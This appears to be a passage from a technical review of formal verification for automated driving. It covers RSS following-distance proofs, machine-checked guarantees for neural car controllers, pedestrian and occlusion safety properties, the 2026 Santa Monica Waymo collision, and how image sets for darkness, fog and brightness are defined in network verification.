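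Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly allowed for this by letting the parameters differ for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues develop that idea by dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, which they call micro-ODDs, such as "flat, dry divided highway at 54 to 56 mph". Within each micro-ODD, the braking rates have strict limits and the RSS proof applies. The uncertainty is then whether the car has picked the right micro-ODD, and the designer can use the weather report, the map and the season to help determine this.

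This separates what can be proved from what has to be estimated, but it doesn't improve the estimate. Switching between micro-ODDs is also a problem. A car following at 40 metres on dry asphalt can't create another 650 metres of gap when it reaches an icy patch, so it has to slow down before the ice, based on a forecast. Koopman and colleagues suggest doing this ahead of bridges in near-freezing weather, but leave the mathematics of switching to future work.

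Another reply is to check the proof's assumptions during the drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves the RSS following rule and adds runtime monitors that detect whether the current situation still matches the proof's model. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, lists later extensions, including PURSS for uncertain perception. The objection is to calling a car provably safe when the proof depends on a value of b that the car has to guess, not to the formula itself.

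### A machine-checked proof for highway driving

RSS specifies how a following car should behave, whatever software drives it. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) asked whether particular neural networks behave that way. They used a highway case study set for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. They worked in differential dynamic logic, which describes systems where software makes decisions at certain moments and physical processes continue in between. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic that checks every step of a proof.

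The model contains two cars of length L on a straight lane. Each has a position, a speed between 0 and a limit V, and an acceleration. The other car may choose any acceleration within its limits at any time. The controlled car chooses a new acceleration at least once every T seconds, and the intervals may be irregular. Its braking capacity may vary during the drive, but it can always brake at the assured rate b. The other car may brake at up to B, and the model requires B to be at least b. This excludes the case where B is less than b, in which Koopman and colleagues found that the RSS formula gives too short a distance.

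The controller may propose any acceleration, subject to a check. When the controlled car is behind, the check starts from this condition:

x_e + v_e² / (2b) + L < x_o + v_o² / (2B)

where x_e and v_e are the controlled car's position and speed, and x_o and v_o are the other car's. It means that if both cars braked now, the follower at its assured rate and the leader as hard as possible, they would stop without touching. A proposal to brake at b or harder passes if this holds. A proposal to accelerate, hold speed or brake gently must leave room for the time until the next decision, so the left side grows by

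(1 + a/b)(v_e T + ½ a T²)

where a is now the proposed acceleration. If gentle braking would bring the car to a halt before the next decision, the check uses the point where it would halt. When a proposal fails, a fallback takes over and brakes at b or harder.

Multiplying out the brackets gives the RSS formula again, with T as the reaction time and the proposed acceleration replacing the greatest possible acceleration. With the numbers from the first RSS example and T = 0.5 seconds, a follower at 30 m/s behind an equally fast leader needs a gap of more than 33.8 metres to brake in time. It needs 48.8 metres to hold its speed until the next decision, and 58.4 metres to accelerate at 3 m/s². At 50 metres it may hold its speed but not accelerate at that rate.

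The invariant is the same check with T replaced by the time left until the controller must run again. Prebet and colleagues showed that the invariant holds after every possible decision and throughout the motion between decisions. The cars therefore never touch, however long the trip lasts, if it starts in a state from which braking is enough to avoid a collision. KeYmaera X checked this theorem and its main lemma in about 36 seconds.

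In a second theorem, the other car is behind, and the controlled car has to accelerate to escape it. This goes beyond RSS, under which a car hit from behind has done nothing wrong. But each theorem involves only one other car, so with one vehicle close ahead and another close behind, the first theorem may require braking and the second acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left a duty to escape cars behind out of RSS for this reason. Their rules for a single lane only set upper limits on acceleration, so a car can work out the limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest.

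### From the proof to a check on the network

The theorem covers any controller whose proposals pass the check or give way to the fallback. A neural network without a fallback inherits the guarantee if it never makes a proposal that fails. In 2024, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this observation into a general method called VerSAILLE. It takes a proof of the kind just described and extracts a formula that relates the controller's inputs to its permitted outputs. What remains to prove about a network g is

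for every state x in the invariant: the output g(x) is permitted in x

If this holds, a theorem by Teuber and colleagues extends the original guarantee to the network for any length of time. Because the invariant already accounts for the driving loop, the verifier only has to check a single decision of the network for every state in the invariant.

Most network verifiers can't check this condition directly, because they accept only linear conditions and stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which approximates the curved boundaries with straight ones and breaks the condition into simple queries that an ordinary verifier can handle. If the verifier reports a violation, Mosaic finds the surrounding region of inputs in which the network, being made of ReLU units, is linear. It then uses exact arithmetic to determine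 whether the violation is real or caused by the approximation. Mosaic produces either a proof or a complete list of the regions in which the network's choice is not permitted.

General-purpose verification tools have begun to handle nonlinear conditions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new standard format that can express them, and the competition included 50 nonlinear queries about a cruise control network.

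### Two trained networks

Prebet and colleagues applied the check to networks trained in highway-env, a driving simulator that came with the case study. Each network receives the positions and speeds of up to five cars and chooses whether its own car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. The networks were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good driving.

The first network failed verification. After 3.6 hours, the verifier had listed 14,917 regions in which the network made a choice that the proof doesn't permit. Such a choice leads to a crash only if the leader then brakes hard enough, so Prebet and colleagues ran simulations from these regions. They found 538 crashes in the simulator's usual traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 when the leader made an emergency stop. They trace the fault to the training, in which leaders rarely braked hard and the car's own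 brakes always worked at full strength.

The training changed for the second network. Most drives now began in states where braking was enough to avoid a collision, and in every control round a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop. The network was also smaller, with two layers of 16 units, because verification effort grows exponentially with network size. It did not crash in 1,000 simulated drives behind a braking leader, so a developer relying on those drives would have considered it safe. But the verifier found 11,059 regions with forbidden choices, and simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in usual traffic and 8,713 behind a braking leader. The number of regions found for each network cannot be used to rank the two, because the second check also included scenes with three to five cars.

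Both networks failed, but the proof was still useful because its condition can also work as a runtime monitor. Prebet and colleagues tested the first network behind a leader that made an emergency stop. The car had only the assured braking available and always started from a state inside the invariant. The network alone crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives. It never crashed when a monitor replaced each forbidden choice with braking. A shield, which picks the network's highest-ranked permitted choice, also prevented every crash. The shielded version held the car's speed in 6.3% of the steps, which the monitored version never did, but the two earned the same average reward. The proof implies zero crashes if the simulator matches the model, so the experiment mainly tests that match and the monitor's code.

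The written specification matched the case study's networks and simulator poorly in several places. The specification's "brake" action always slows a moving car, but in the supplied networks it lowered a target speed by one notch. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore respond to "brake" by speeding up towards 15 m/s. The proof does not cover such a controller, so Prebet and colleagues had to train their own networks with direct control of the acceleration. The simulator also occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range, and they had to loosen the shield's check to keep the shield active.

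In 221 of the second network's simulated crashes, the car made an emergency stop, although the theorem rules out crashes in that case. These crashes occurred because the simulator calculated the cars' positions in time steps that were too coarse, which made the positions slightly wrong. For example, a simulator that updates a car's position every tenth of a second, using the car's speed at the start of each step, overestimates the stopping distance from 30 m/s by 1.5 metres. With finer steps, the 221 crashes disappeared, but nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained.

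Prebet and colleagues trusted the specification each time, but concede that this won't always be right. If the documents had been vaguer, the researchers could not have told whether the network, the simulator or the model was at fault. A manufacturer would face the same question with a real car in place of the simulator.

### Five seconds of cruise control

Other tools compute reachable sets forward through the loop for a limited time and need no invariant. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of a yearly friendly competition between such tools. One benchmark is an adaptive cruise controller, a network with five layers of 20 units. The controller's inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the leader and the difference in speed.

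The leader starts 79 to 100 metres ahead of the follower, driving at 32 to 32.2 m/s while the follower drives at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The leader then slows down with a commanded deceleration of 2 m/s². A verification tool has to prove that for the next 5 seconds the distance between them stays above 10 metres plus the distance the follower would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, which comes to 52 metres at 30 m/s. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved this in 3.1 seconds.

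The result covers far less than the ABZ theorem. The leader performs one known manoeuvre, at a quarter of the braking that the RSS example allowed for, and the starting speeds vary by only 0.2 m/s. After the 5 seconds, the leader is still moving at about 23 m/s and slowing down. The proof cannot be repeated for the next 5 seconds because that speed is outside the range of starting speeds.

In return, the benchmark models more of the physics, including air drag and a delay between the command and the car's response, whereas in the ABZ model a car takes on its new acceleration instantly. Verifying the benchmark also didn't require finding an invariant, which gets harder as the equations become more detailed. Discrete-time versions of the benchmark lose some of this realism. *Closing the Loop* (2026) evaluates tools on nine of the competition's problems, including cruise control, after replacing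 continuous motion with the same kind of time steps that caused the spurious crashes in highway-env. A proof about such a version holds for the stepped equations, and extending it to continuous motion requires bounding the difference between the two.

Teuber and colleagues report that the closed-loop tools they tested could not provide guarantees that hold for unlimited time, because approximation errors build up, as they did in the lane-keeping example. But their own cruise control problem is easier in one respect, since its leader drives at a constant speed, so the comparison doesn't show that their method would succeed against a leader that brakes at will. When Prebet and colleagues let the leader brake at will, the method still gave a definite answer, but it was "unsafe" for both networks.

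### Exact positions and speeds

All the networks in these studies receive the positions and speeds as numbers, and the proofs hold only if those numbers are correct. None of the systems uses a camera, so the calculations don't include light or weather.

A designer can allow for small errors in the measured distance. If the measurement is never more than 5 metres too long, subtracting 5 metres before applying the condition is enough, though the car then keeps a longer gap. This doesn't work when the perception system fails to report the car ahead. The controller then computes its safe distance to the next vehicle it detects, or to none, and the runtime monitor approves the command to accelerate because it uses the same list of vehicles.

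## Pedestrians, hidden road users and unavoidable collisions

A leading car can't brake harder than its tyres allow, and this limit keeps the safe following distance finite. The controller has much less to rely on with pedestrians. Someone waiting at the kerb can be in the car's path a second later, and someone behind a parked van may be almost in it before any sensor can detect them. A guarantee for pedestrians therefore has to promise less than "no collision" or assume more about what people do.

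### States from which no command helps

A car that drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h), reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² covers 3 metres while reacting and 7.1 metres while braking. If a person steps out 6 metres ahead and there is no room to steer around them, the car hits them at 7.6 m/s, however good its controller is. At 5 m/s the car needs only 3.3 metres to stop, but its stopping distance is zero only when it is already stationary. So if the set W of permitted disturbances lets a person step out at any distance, the claim "no collision, whatever others do" is false for every moving car. The claim is also false for a stationary car, because someone can still run into it.

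Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, gave the underlying idea a formal definition. A state is an inevitable collision state if the vehicle eventually hits an obstacle no matter which trajectory it follows from there. In the notation of the safety claim, with A as the set of collisions:

s₀ is an inevitable collision state if, for every sequence of commands, there is a step t with sₜ ∈ A

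A collision becomes unavoidable before physical contact occurs. The follower in the previous section that was travelling at 30 m/s only 20 metres behind a stationary car could no longer avoid a collision, unless it had a free lane beside it.

*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, describes how the set of states from which a vehicle can't avoid a collision grows with the square of its speed. If the vehicle could stop instantly, the set would contain only the collisions themselves. LaValle also distinguishes being in this set from being stuck. A car that can't reverse out of a blind alley is stuck, but it can still avoid a collision by stopping and staying there.

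The definition is harder to use when the obstacle can choose how to move. Whether the car at 10 m/s is already lost depends on whether the person at the kerb is about to step out, and the controller doesn't have that information. A cautious verifier can count a state as lost whenever some permitted movement of the person would lead to a collision. On a street with people on both pavements, this rules out nearly every state in which a car is moving at a normal speed.

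### Properties that can be proved

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved a series of weaker properties for a robot that moves in two dimensions among stationary and moving obstacles. They start from the requirement that the robot should never be to blame for a collision. They don't assume that everyone else behaves well, so obstacles may move in any way up to a known top speed. Platzer co-authored both this paper and the highway proof by Prebet and colleagues, and both proofs use differential dynamic logic.

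Static safety means that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. It does not protect a child who runs into the road, because a car could hit the child at full speed without violating the property.

Passive safety covers moving obstacles as well. It allows a collision only if the robot has already stopped when it happens. To see what this demands of a car, suppose a child runs straight towards it at a speed of up to V. The child keeps running while the car reacts and brakes, so the gap at the moment when the car notices must exceed

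vρ + v²/(2b) + V(ρ + v/b)

where v is the car's speed, ρ its reaction time and b its braking rate. The first two terms are the car's stopping distance and the last is how far the child gets in the meantime. With the car from the example above and a child running at 4 m/s, the car needs about 17 metres, of which the child covers 7. If the child then runs into the stationary bumper, the property still holds. That may sound like a technicality, but most of the harm in such accidents comes from the car's speed, and passive safety brings it down to zero.

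Mitsch and colleagues criticise passive safety because a robot can satisfy it by stopping in a terrible place. For example, a car can brake to a halt directly in front of a fast cyclist and still meet the requirement, because it is at rest when the cyclist hits it. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid the collision themselves. The proof must then show that the robot can stop in every possible case and that the obstacle has at least one way to stop too. It must also assume a longest reaction time and a weakest braking rate for the obstacle. If the running child needs half a second to react and can slow down at 4 m/s², they need another 4 metres, and the required gap grows from 17 to 21 metres. The proof does not show that a nine-year-old chasing a ball would use those 4 metres to stop.

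A fourth property, passive orientation safety, allows for sensors that don't cover everything around the robot. It limits the robot's responsibility to certain directions, such as the front and sides, so whoever runs into it from behind is at fault. A child in front of the car still falls within its responsibility.

A robot that never moves has all four properties, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robot can reach its waypoints and get through intersections under stated conditions. Their bounds are symbols rather than numbers, so the same proof holds for a walking adult and a running child. But someone has to set the pedestrians' top speed, and a higher value makes the robot keep further away from everyone. The proof also assumes that the robot's error in locating obstacles is bounded.

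### Where a person can be in one second

Between "people may do anything" and "people will do what we expect" lies set-based prediction, which computes every place that a person could reach by a given time. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed this approach for road traffic, and Koschi and colleagues applied it to pedestrians in 2018. It is a reachable-set calculation for someone else's body instead of the car. If p is the person's position, u their velocity, V their top speed and a their greatest acceleration, then after t seconds they must be inside both of these discs:

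centre p, radius V t  
centre p + u t, radius ½ a t²

The first disc follows from the speed limit and the second from the acceleration limit. The car is safe if it stays outside the overlap of the discs, widened by the size of a body, at every moment of its planned manoeuvre.

A person is standing still 1.5 metres to the side of the car's path. If V is 2 m/s, a brisk walk, and a is 4 m/s², both discs have a radius of 2 metres after one second. The person can move only 1.5 metres in that time, because reaching full speed takes half a second, so the prediction is slightly too large, but on the safe side.

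To be passively safe, the car must be at rest by the time the person could touch it, one second after the first step. The car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², so it may pass the person at no more than 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 m/s, about 18 km/h. Above that speed, a car of ordinary length will at some point be unable either to stop in time or to get its whole length past the person first. With the oversized discs, the calculated arrival time falls to 0.87 seconds and the limit to 4.0 m/s. If the proof covers only people who end up in front of the car, and not those who walk into its side, the limit in the exact calculation doubles to 9.8 m/s. For someone standing half a metre from the car's path, passive safety allows 1.4 m/s, which is walking pace.

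A car that drove past every bus stop at walking pace would be impractical, so designers add traffic rules to the prediction of pedestrian movement. If pedestrians enter the roadway only at crossings, their reachable sets end at the kerb everywhere else, and the car may pass the stop at 50 km/h.

The proof covers only people who obey the rule. Once someone steps onto the road, the prediction has to drop the rule for that person and let the set spread across the lanes. At 50 km/h the car needs about 18 metres to stop, so if the person is closer than that, the new set may already cover road that the car can't avoid. A prediction can drop the rule a little earlier, as soon as someone is heading for the kerb too fast to stop before it. At 2 m/s, with the same acceleration limit, that happens half a metre from the kerb and gives the car an extra quarter of a second.

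Another way to shrink the set is to estimate the pedestrian's intention. Du, Huang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, using a Polaris GEM, the same model of small electric car as in the LaneNet study. Their software considers three intentions: crossing the car's path, walking alongside it in the same direction, and walking alongside it in the opposite direction. For each intention, it simulates 200 pedestrians, compares their predicted positions with the camera's measurements and gives more weight to those that fit. It then predicts a single trajectory from the most probable intention. A reachability tool computes where the car could be over the next few seconds, and the car brakes if those positions come too close to the pedestrian's predicted trajectory. The whole analysis takes about 0.1 seconds.

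This lets the car drive past someone who is clearly walking along the road. But the monitor checks only the most probable intention. If the estimate is 55% for walking on and 45% for crossing, it ignores the crossing. The monitor computes the car's reachable set carefully but represents the pedestrian, whose motion is more uncertain, by a single predicted path.

Du and colleagues' system estimates a pedestrian's distance from their apparent width in the image, assuming that people are 0.47 metres wide. The position error stayed within half a metre in their tests. But by the same calculation, a child 0.3 metres wide who is 6 metres away would appear to be 9.4 metres away.

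### A possible pedestrian behind every parked car

All these predictions begin with a person whom the car has detected. What a car can guarantee depends on what it can perceive, a relationship that Fraichard has made a subject of his later research, and in a city parked vehicles hide much of the pavement. Occlusion is the term for this. A verifier can handle it by assuming that a pedestrian stands at every edge beyond which the sensors can't see: the corner of a van, the end of a hedge, the gap between two queueing cars. The car then has to be able to stop before the nearest point where this imagined person could enter its path. If that point is d metres away, the highest permitted speed follows from the stopping distance:

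vρ + v²/(2b) = d, so v = √(b²ρ² + 2bd) − bρ

With a reaction time ρ = 0.3 seconds and braking deceleration b = 7 m/s², the maximum speed is about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h) for a sight distance of 5 metres, 9.9 m/s (36 km/h) for 10 metres and 14.8 m/s (53 km/h) for 20 metres. Doubling the sight distance raises the maximum speed by only about half, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the maximum for 10 metres falls to 7.8 m/s. A driver who takes a full second to react must stay below 6.7 m/s for the same 10 metres, even on a dry road.

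The distance d shrinks as the car approaches the end of the van. When the front bumper is one metre from the end, the formula allows 2.2 m/s, and at the edge it requires the car to stop. Taken literally, the rule would bring the car almost to a halt beside every parked vehicle. However, a hidden person also needs time to get from the edge into the car's path. If they start from rest 1.5 metres to the side, the calculation is the same as for the visible person, and the car may pass at 4.9 m/s, or at 9.8 m/s if only frontal collisions count.

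But a hidden child may already be running. At 4 m/s, the child crosses a one-metre gap in a quarter of a second. The car is still reacting by then, so no speed would make passing that van passively safe. The car can leave a wider gap if the street allows it. Otherwise the proof has to assume that hidden people move below some maximum speed or that they don't run into the road, so it won't cover every child. The RSS rules also rely on assumptions about what a hidden person may reasonably do.

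The planner in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Schratter, Bouton and colleagues, 2019) assigns a probability to a pedestrian being in each hidden spot, instead of assuming that one is or isn't there. It chooses the car's speed by weighing the penalty for a collision against the penalty for driving slowly, and brakes at up to 4 m/s². Automatic emergency braking serves as a backup, braking at up to 10 m/s² when it predicts a collision that would otherwise be unavoidable. Both were tested in simulation, with the car approaching at 50 km/h, in crossing scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme. In one scenario, a child emerges from behind an obstacle.

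Emergency braking alone failed in poor visibility because the car was already going too fast when the system detected the child. When the planner slowed the car beforehand, some settings avoided every collision, and the planner and emergency brake together did so at a higher average speed than the planner alone. The higher the assumed probability of a hidden pedestrian, the slower the car drove and the less often it needed the emergency brake. Schratter and colleagues also included a run with the obstacle but no child, to detect a system that scores well by driving very slowly past everything.

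The result of zero collisions comes from simulation and applies only to the scenarios tested. The child in the test moves at 5 km/h, an ordinary walking speed, and the planner assumes that no pedestrian exceeds 2 m/s (7.2 km/h), so neither the test nor the assumption covers a running child.

### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

One collision with such a child is unusually well documented. At about 8:30 on a Friday morning, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), she suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car detected her as soon as she began to appear. It braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The impact speed is Waymo's own figure. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the report that Waymo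 had to file with the US road-safety regulator, lists 6 mph and states that the car was within its operational design domain.

The official accounts differ on where she came from. The regulator's opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), describes her running from behind a double-parked SUV. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, had video from the school and from the car. Its preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queueing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. She got out of the last one and crossed in front of it, behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The difference matters for a proof, because one that assumed pedestrians could emerge only from behind parked vehicles, and not from gaps in a queue, would not have covered this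 case.

Of the properties above, the car met only static safety, since no account mentions contact with a stationary vehicle. It was not passively safe, because it was still moving when it hit her, and the NTSB confirms that it kept braking afterwards. It therefore also failed passive friendly safety, which is stricter. It did not meet passive orientation safety either, because the contact was near the front right headlight. This does not contradict the theorems of Mitsch and colleagues, which apply to robots that follow their control rules and have correct information about where the obstacles are.

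If the car had the reaction time and braking rate assumed above, which were not measured on this car, braking could no longer prevent contact once she came into view. At 17 mph, it would need 6.4 metres to stop. Since it reached her at 6 mph, it must have had about 5.9 metres, half a metre too little.

The car could have been travelling more slowly before she appeared. Under constant braking, the distance used depends on the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes as much road as stopping from √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph. A slower car also covers less ground while it reacts. A car doing 15 mph would therefore have stopped short of her if she had appeared at the same distance, whatever the true reaction time and braking rate were. This holds even if the 17 mph figure was rounded up from 16.5, which gives 15.4 mph instead of 15.9.

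Fifteen miles per hour is also the speed limit in the school zone that the car had just left. According to the NTSB, the collision took place about 40 feet beyond the end of that zone, where the limit is 25 mph. The car was driving well below that limit, but slightly too fast for its view of the road. At 25 mph, on the same assumptions, it would have hit her at about 21 mph.

Waymo compares its car with a model of a fully attentive human driver, who would have hit the child at about 14 mph "in this same situation". If both brake at 7 m/s² from 17 mph, the difference between the human's 14 mph and the car's 6 mph means that the human brakes 0.3 seconds later. That is a real benefit, and the lower speed reduces the energy of the impact by a factor of more than five. But if the modelled human also arrives at 17 mph, as the wording suggests, the comparison only tests how quickly each reacts.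 It does not show whether a careful parent who knows the street at drop-off time would have been driving that fast.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" so close to a school, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The investigation also covers how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and near school zones, including whether it obeys posted speed limits. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March. A Reuters report of 9 November 2026, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the January investigation but gives no outcome.

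Waymo's reply to NHTSA's questions would be the most useful document for learning which assumptions the car's driving relied on. NHTSA asked how the company identifies school zones and how its cars detect and classify children and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy.

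## Light and weather: which images a proof covers

Darkness, fog and low sun affect a camera-based controller by changing the pixels it receives. In the safety claim, the set C stands for all permitted light and weather, but a tool that bounds a network's output needs a set of images, each an array of brightness values. "The car steers safely at night" then becomes the claim that, for every image x in a set X, the network's command stays within stated limits. Somebody has to decide which images belong to X, the condition set.

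If a condition set includes images that no camera would record, the proof may fail because of them, and a good controller goes without a certificate. Leaving out images that cameras record at night is more dangerous, because the proof can then succeed even though the car can still leave the road at night. This mistake is also harder to notice, since the calculation doesn't depend on the missing images.

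### Independent changes to each pixel

Proofs of local robustness, the narrower property from the first section, use this condition set around a recorded image x⁰:

X = { x : |xᵢ − xᵢ⁰| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

A set that lets each pixel's brightness change independently by up to ε suits sensor noise and deliberate tampering, such as the altered images that steered a simulated aircraft off its taxiway, but it doesn't suit darkness. Suppose a lane line has a brightness of 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the asphalt 0.4. If the line falls to 0.3 at night, ε has to be at least 0.5 to include the night image. But at ε = 0.2 the set already contains an image in which the line and asphalt are the same grey, and above 0.2 it contains images with a brighter line in the wrong place. A controller that relies on lane lines can't give the same command for all these images.

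A small ε avoids this but leaves out harmless changes. Brightening the whole image by 5% puts it outside a set with ε = 0.01. Estornell and colleagues point out that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, so a set wide enough to include the resulting image would give useless bounds.

Verification tools can fail to give useful bounds even for very small sets of images. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 234,136 parameters to find the centre of a Lego road in images of 112 by 112 pixels. For perturbations of size ε = 0.001, the computed bounds placed the centre's horizontal position between pixels 9 and 107. For ε = 0.01, they covered the entire image. Adding the robustness requirement to the training didn't narrow the bounds. Bukhari and colleagues take this to mean the network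 is sensitive to small changes, but the bounds are over-approximations, so their width may come from the tool. They also note that any such guarantee holds only around the 385 images in their data.

### Brightness, contrast and rotation

Light rarely changes one pixel at a time. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, describe a change by a few parameters that apply to the whole image. For contrast α and brightness β, every pixel x becomes

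x′ = min(1, max(0, (1 + α)x + β))

The verifier now has two unknowns, α and β, instead of the 12,544 pixels of a 112-by-112 image. Limiting a value z to the range from 0 to 1 is the same as computing ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so Mohapatra and colleagues add the image change as a layer in front of the network. An ordinary bound-propagation tool can then take α and β as input.

To see the benefit, suppose an image has two pixels, one of the lane line and one of the asphalt, and a network outputs the line's brightness minus the asphalt's. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, as long as neither pixel reaches white, but changing each pixel independently by up to 0.1 can shift the output by up to 0.2 in either direction. On networks that classify digits, everyday objects and traffic signs, Mohapatra and colleagues certified ranges roughly 100 to 1,000 times as large as when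 they translated the same changes into sets of pixel changes.

The formula leaves out most of what happens at dusk. It changes any two equally bright pixels in the same way, whereas headlights brighten the nearby road and leave an equally grey wall dark. It therefore can't represent fog, whose effect depends on distance, or a shadow that darkens only part of the scene. The formula also produces images that a camera would be unlikely to record, such as a street where the sunlit and shaded areas darken by the same amount.

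Parameters can also describe geometric changes such as rotation. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), Yang, Laurel and colleagues verified a steering network for rotations of up to 2 degrees either way. The network followed a design published by Nvidia, and the images were real road images from the Udacity driving dataset. Each pixel of a rotated image is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels in the original, so the verifier computes the range of values each pixel can take over a small range of angles and passes these ranges through the network.

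After ordinary training, the certified steering range was 180 degrees wide, so the method could prove nothing. Yang and colleagues then added a second term to the training objective: the worst error that the bounds allow over a small, randomly placed range of angles. This reduced the certified width to 5.43 degrees and the mean steering error from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees. Dropout, a standard training technique, gave a lower error of 4.85 degrees but a certified width of 178 degrees, so improving accuracy alone doesn't ensure a narrow certified range.

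Whether 5.43 degrees is narrow enough depends on whether it refers to the front wheels or the steering wheel. If it refers to the front wheels, it is more than six times the 0.84-degree tolerance in the lane-keeping calculation. A steering wheel typically turns about fifteen times as far as the front wheels, so if the figure refers to the steering wheel, the front wheels would move by less than half a degree, which is within the tolerance.

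A 2-degree rotation represents a camera mounted slightly crooked or a car leaning to one side. It leaves corners with no source pixels, which the method fills with black by default, unlike a real camera image. Rotation also doesn't represent sideways movement, which shifts nearby objects in the image more than distant ones. Estornell and colleagues address this by moving each object separately and then reassembling the image. They computed closed-loop reachable sets for three standard control exercises, including a pole balanced on a cart, with images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the images for a single time step took 4 to 26 seconds. The method needs a scene that splits neatly into known objects, like the simulated pole and cart, so it doesn't suit a wet high street. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) goes further and bounds all images that a continuous range of camera positions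 can produce in a scene model learned from photographs.

### Image sets learned from examples

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, learn the condition set from data instead of writing a formula. Their method, SEVIN, trains an encoder network that compresses each grey image of 80 by 64 pixels from the CARLA driving simulator into eight numbers, and a decoder network that turns eight numbers back into an image. The decoder's images are fed to the controller, so the verifier can bound the steering over a region of eight numbers rather than 5,120 pixels. The region for left turns is the smallest convex shape around the encoded left-turn images, slightly enlarged. To cover changes in brightness, they retrain both networks with added copies of the images, brightened or darkened at random.

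The tests covered two controllers, the small NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, and five requirements. Two requirements concern only the direction of steering. Images that call for a left turn must not produce a command to the right, and vice versa. The other three require the command to stay within a range, such as 0.1 to 0.4 for a moderate right turn. Both controllers met all five on unaltered images. With brightness between 80% and 120% of the original, NvidiaNet failed the moderate-right requirement, while ResNet18 still met all five between 60% and 140%. Between 50% and 150%, ResNet18 failed two, including the rule that right-turn images must not produce left steering. Under motion blur, ResNet18 met every requirement, and NvidiaNet failed one at the stronger of two blur levels. Nearly all successful checks took less than a second, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for checks that used bounds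 on the pixels themselves.

To get this speed, Parameshwaran and Wang explicitly assume that the controller steers almost the same on a decoded image as on the original. They aim for a difference of about 1% but don't prove it for every image. The decoder also produces images that no camera recorded, and anything the decoder can't reproduce, perhaps a cyclist or a patch of oil, is outside the set.

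The labels are another weakness. The text describes them as the steering recorded in the simulator, but the formal definition sorts images by the controller's own output. By that definition, a controller that wrongly steers left at a right-hand bend puts the image into the left-turn set and so meets the requirement. Even with correct labels, a controller that steers only slightly right in a sharp right-hand bend is turning in the correct direction but takes the car off the road. SEVIN does not yet include the car's motion, which Parameshwaran and Wang leave for later work.

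### Blends of two rendered images

Ghalan and colleagues let the CARLA simulator produce the weather. At each of many camera positions along a road, they render one image in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. The condition set consists of all blends of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_condition − x_clear), with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1

The image is clear at s = 0 and shows the condition at full strength at s = 1. The only unknown in the verification is s, but each pixel can change differently as s varies. At night, the simulated headlights brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the others darken, which no single brightness setting could reproduce.

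The method needs a simulator because the two images must come from exactly the same position. Ghalan and colleagues considered a public dataset that pairs photographs of the same places in good and bad weather, but each pair comes from two separate drives, so the viewpoint and the parked cars also differ. They also tried a physical formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, explaining about 85% of the variation in the road area, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. So an image set that looks right to a person can still be wrong for a particular network.

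Blends of clear and foggy images have a similar weakness between their two ends. The usual model of fog multiplies the contrast of an object at distance d by e^(−kd), where k is the fog's density. For a dense fog with k = 0.05 per metre, the table compares the contrast that remains in fog half as dense with the contrast in a half-and-half blend of the clear and dense-fog images.

| Distance | Dense fog | Fog half as dense | Blend at s = 0.5 |
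|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 37% | 61% | 68% |
| 100 m | 1% | 8% | 50% |

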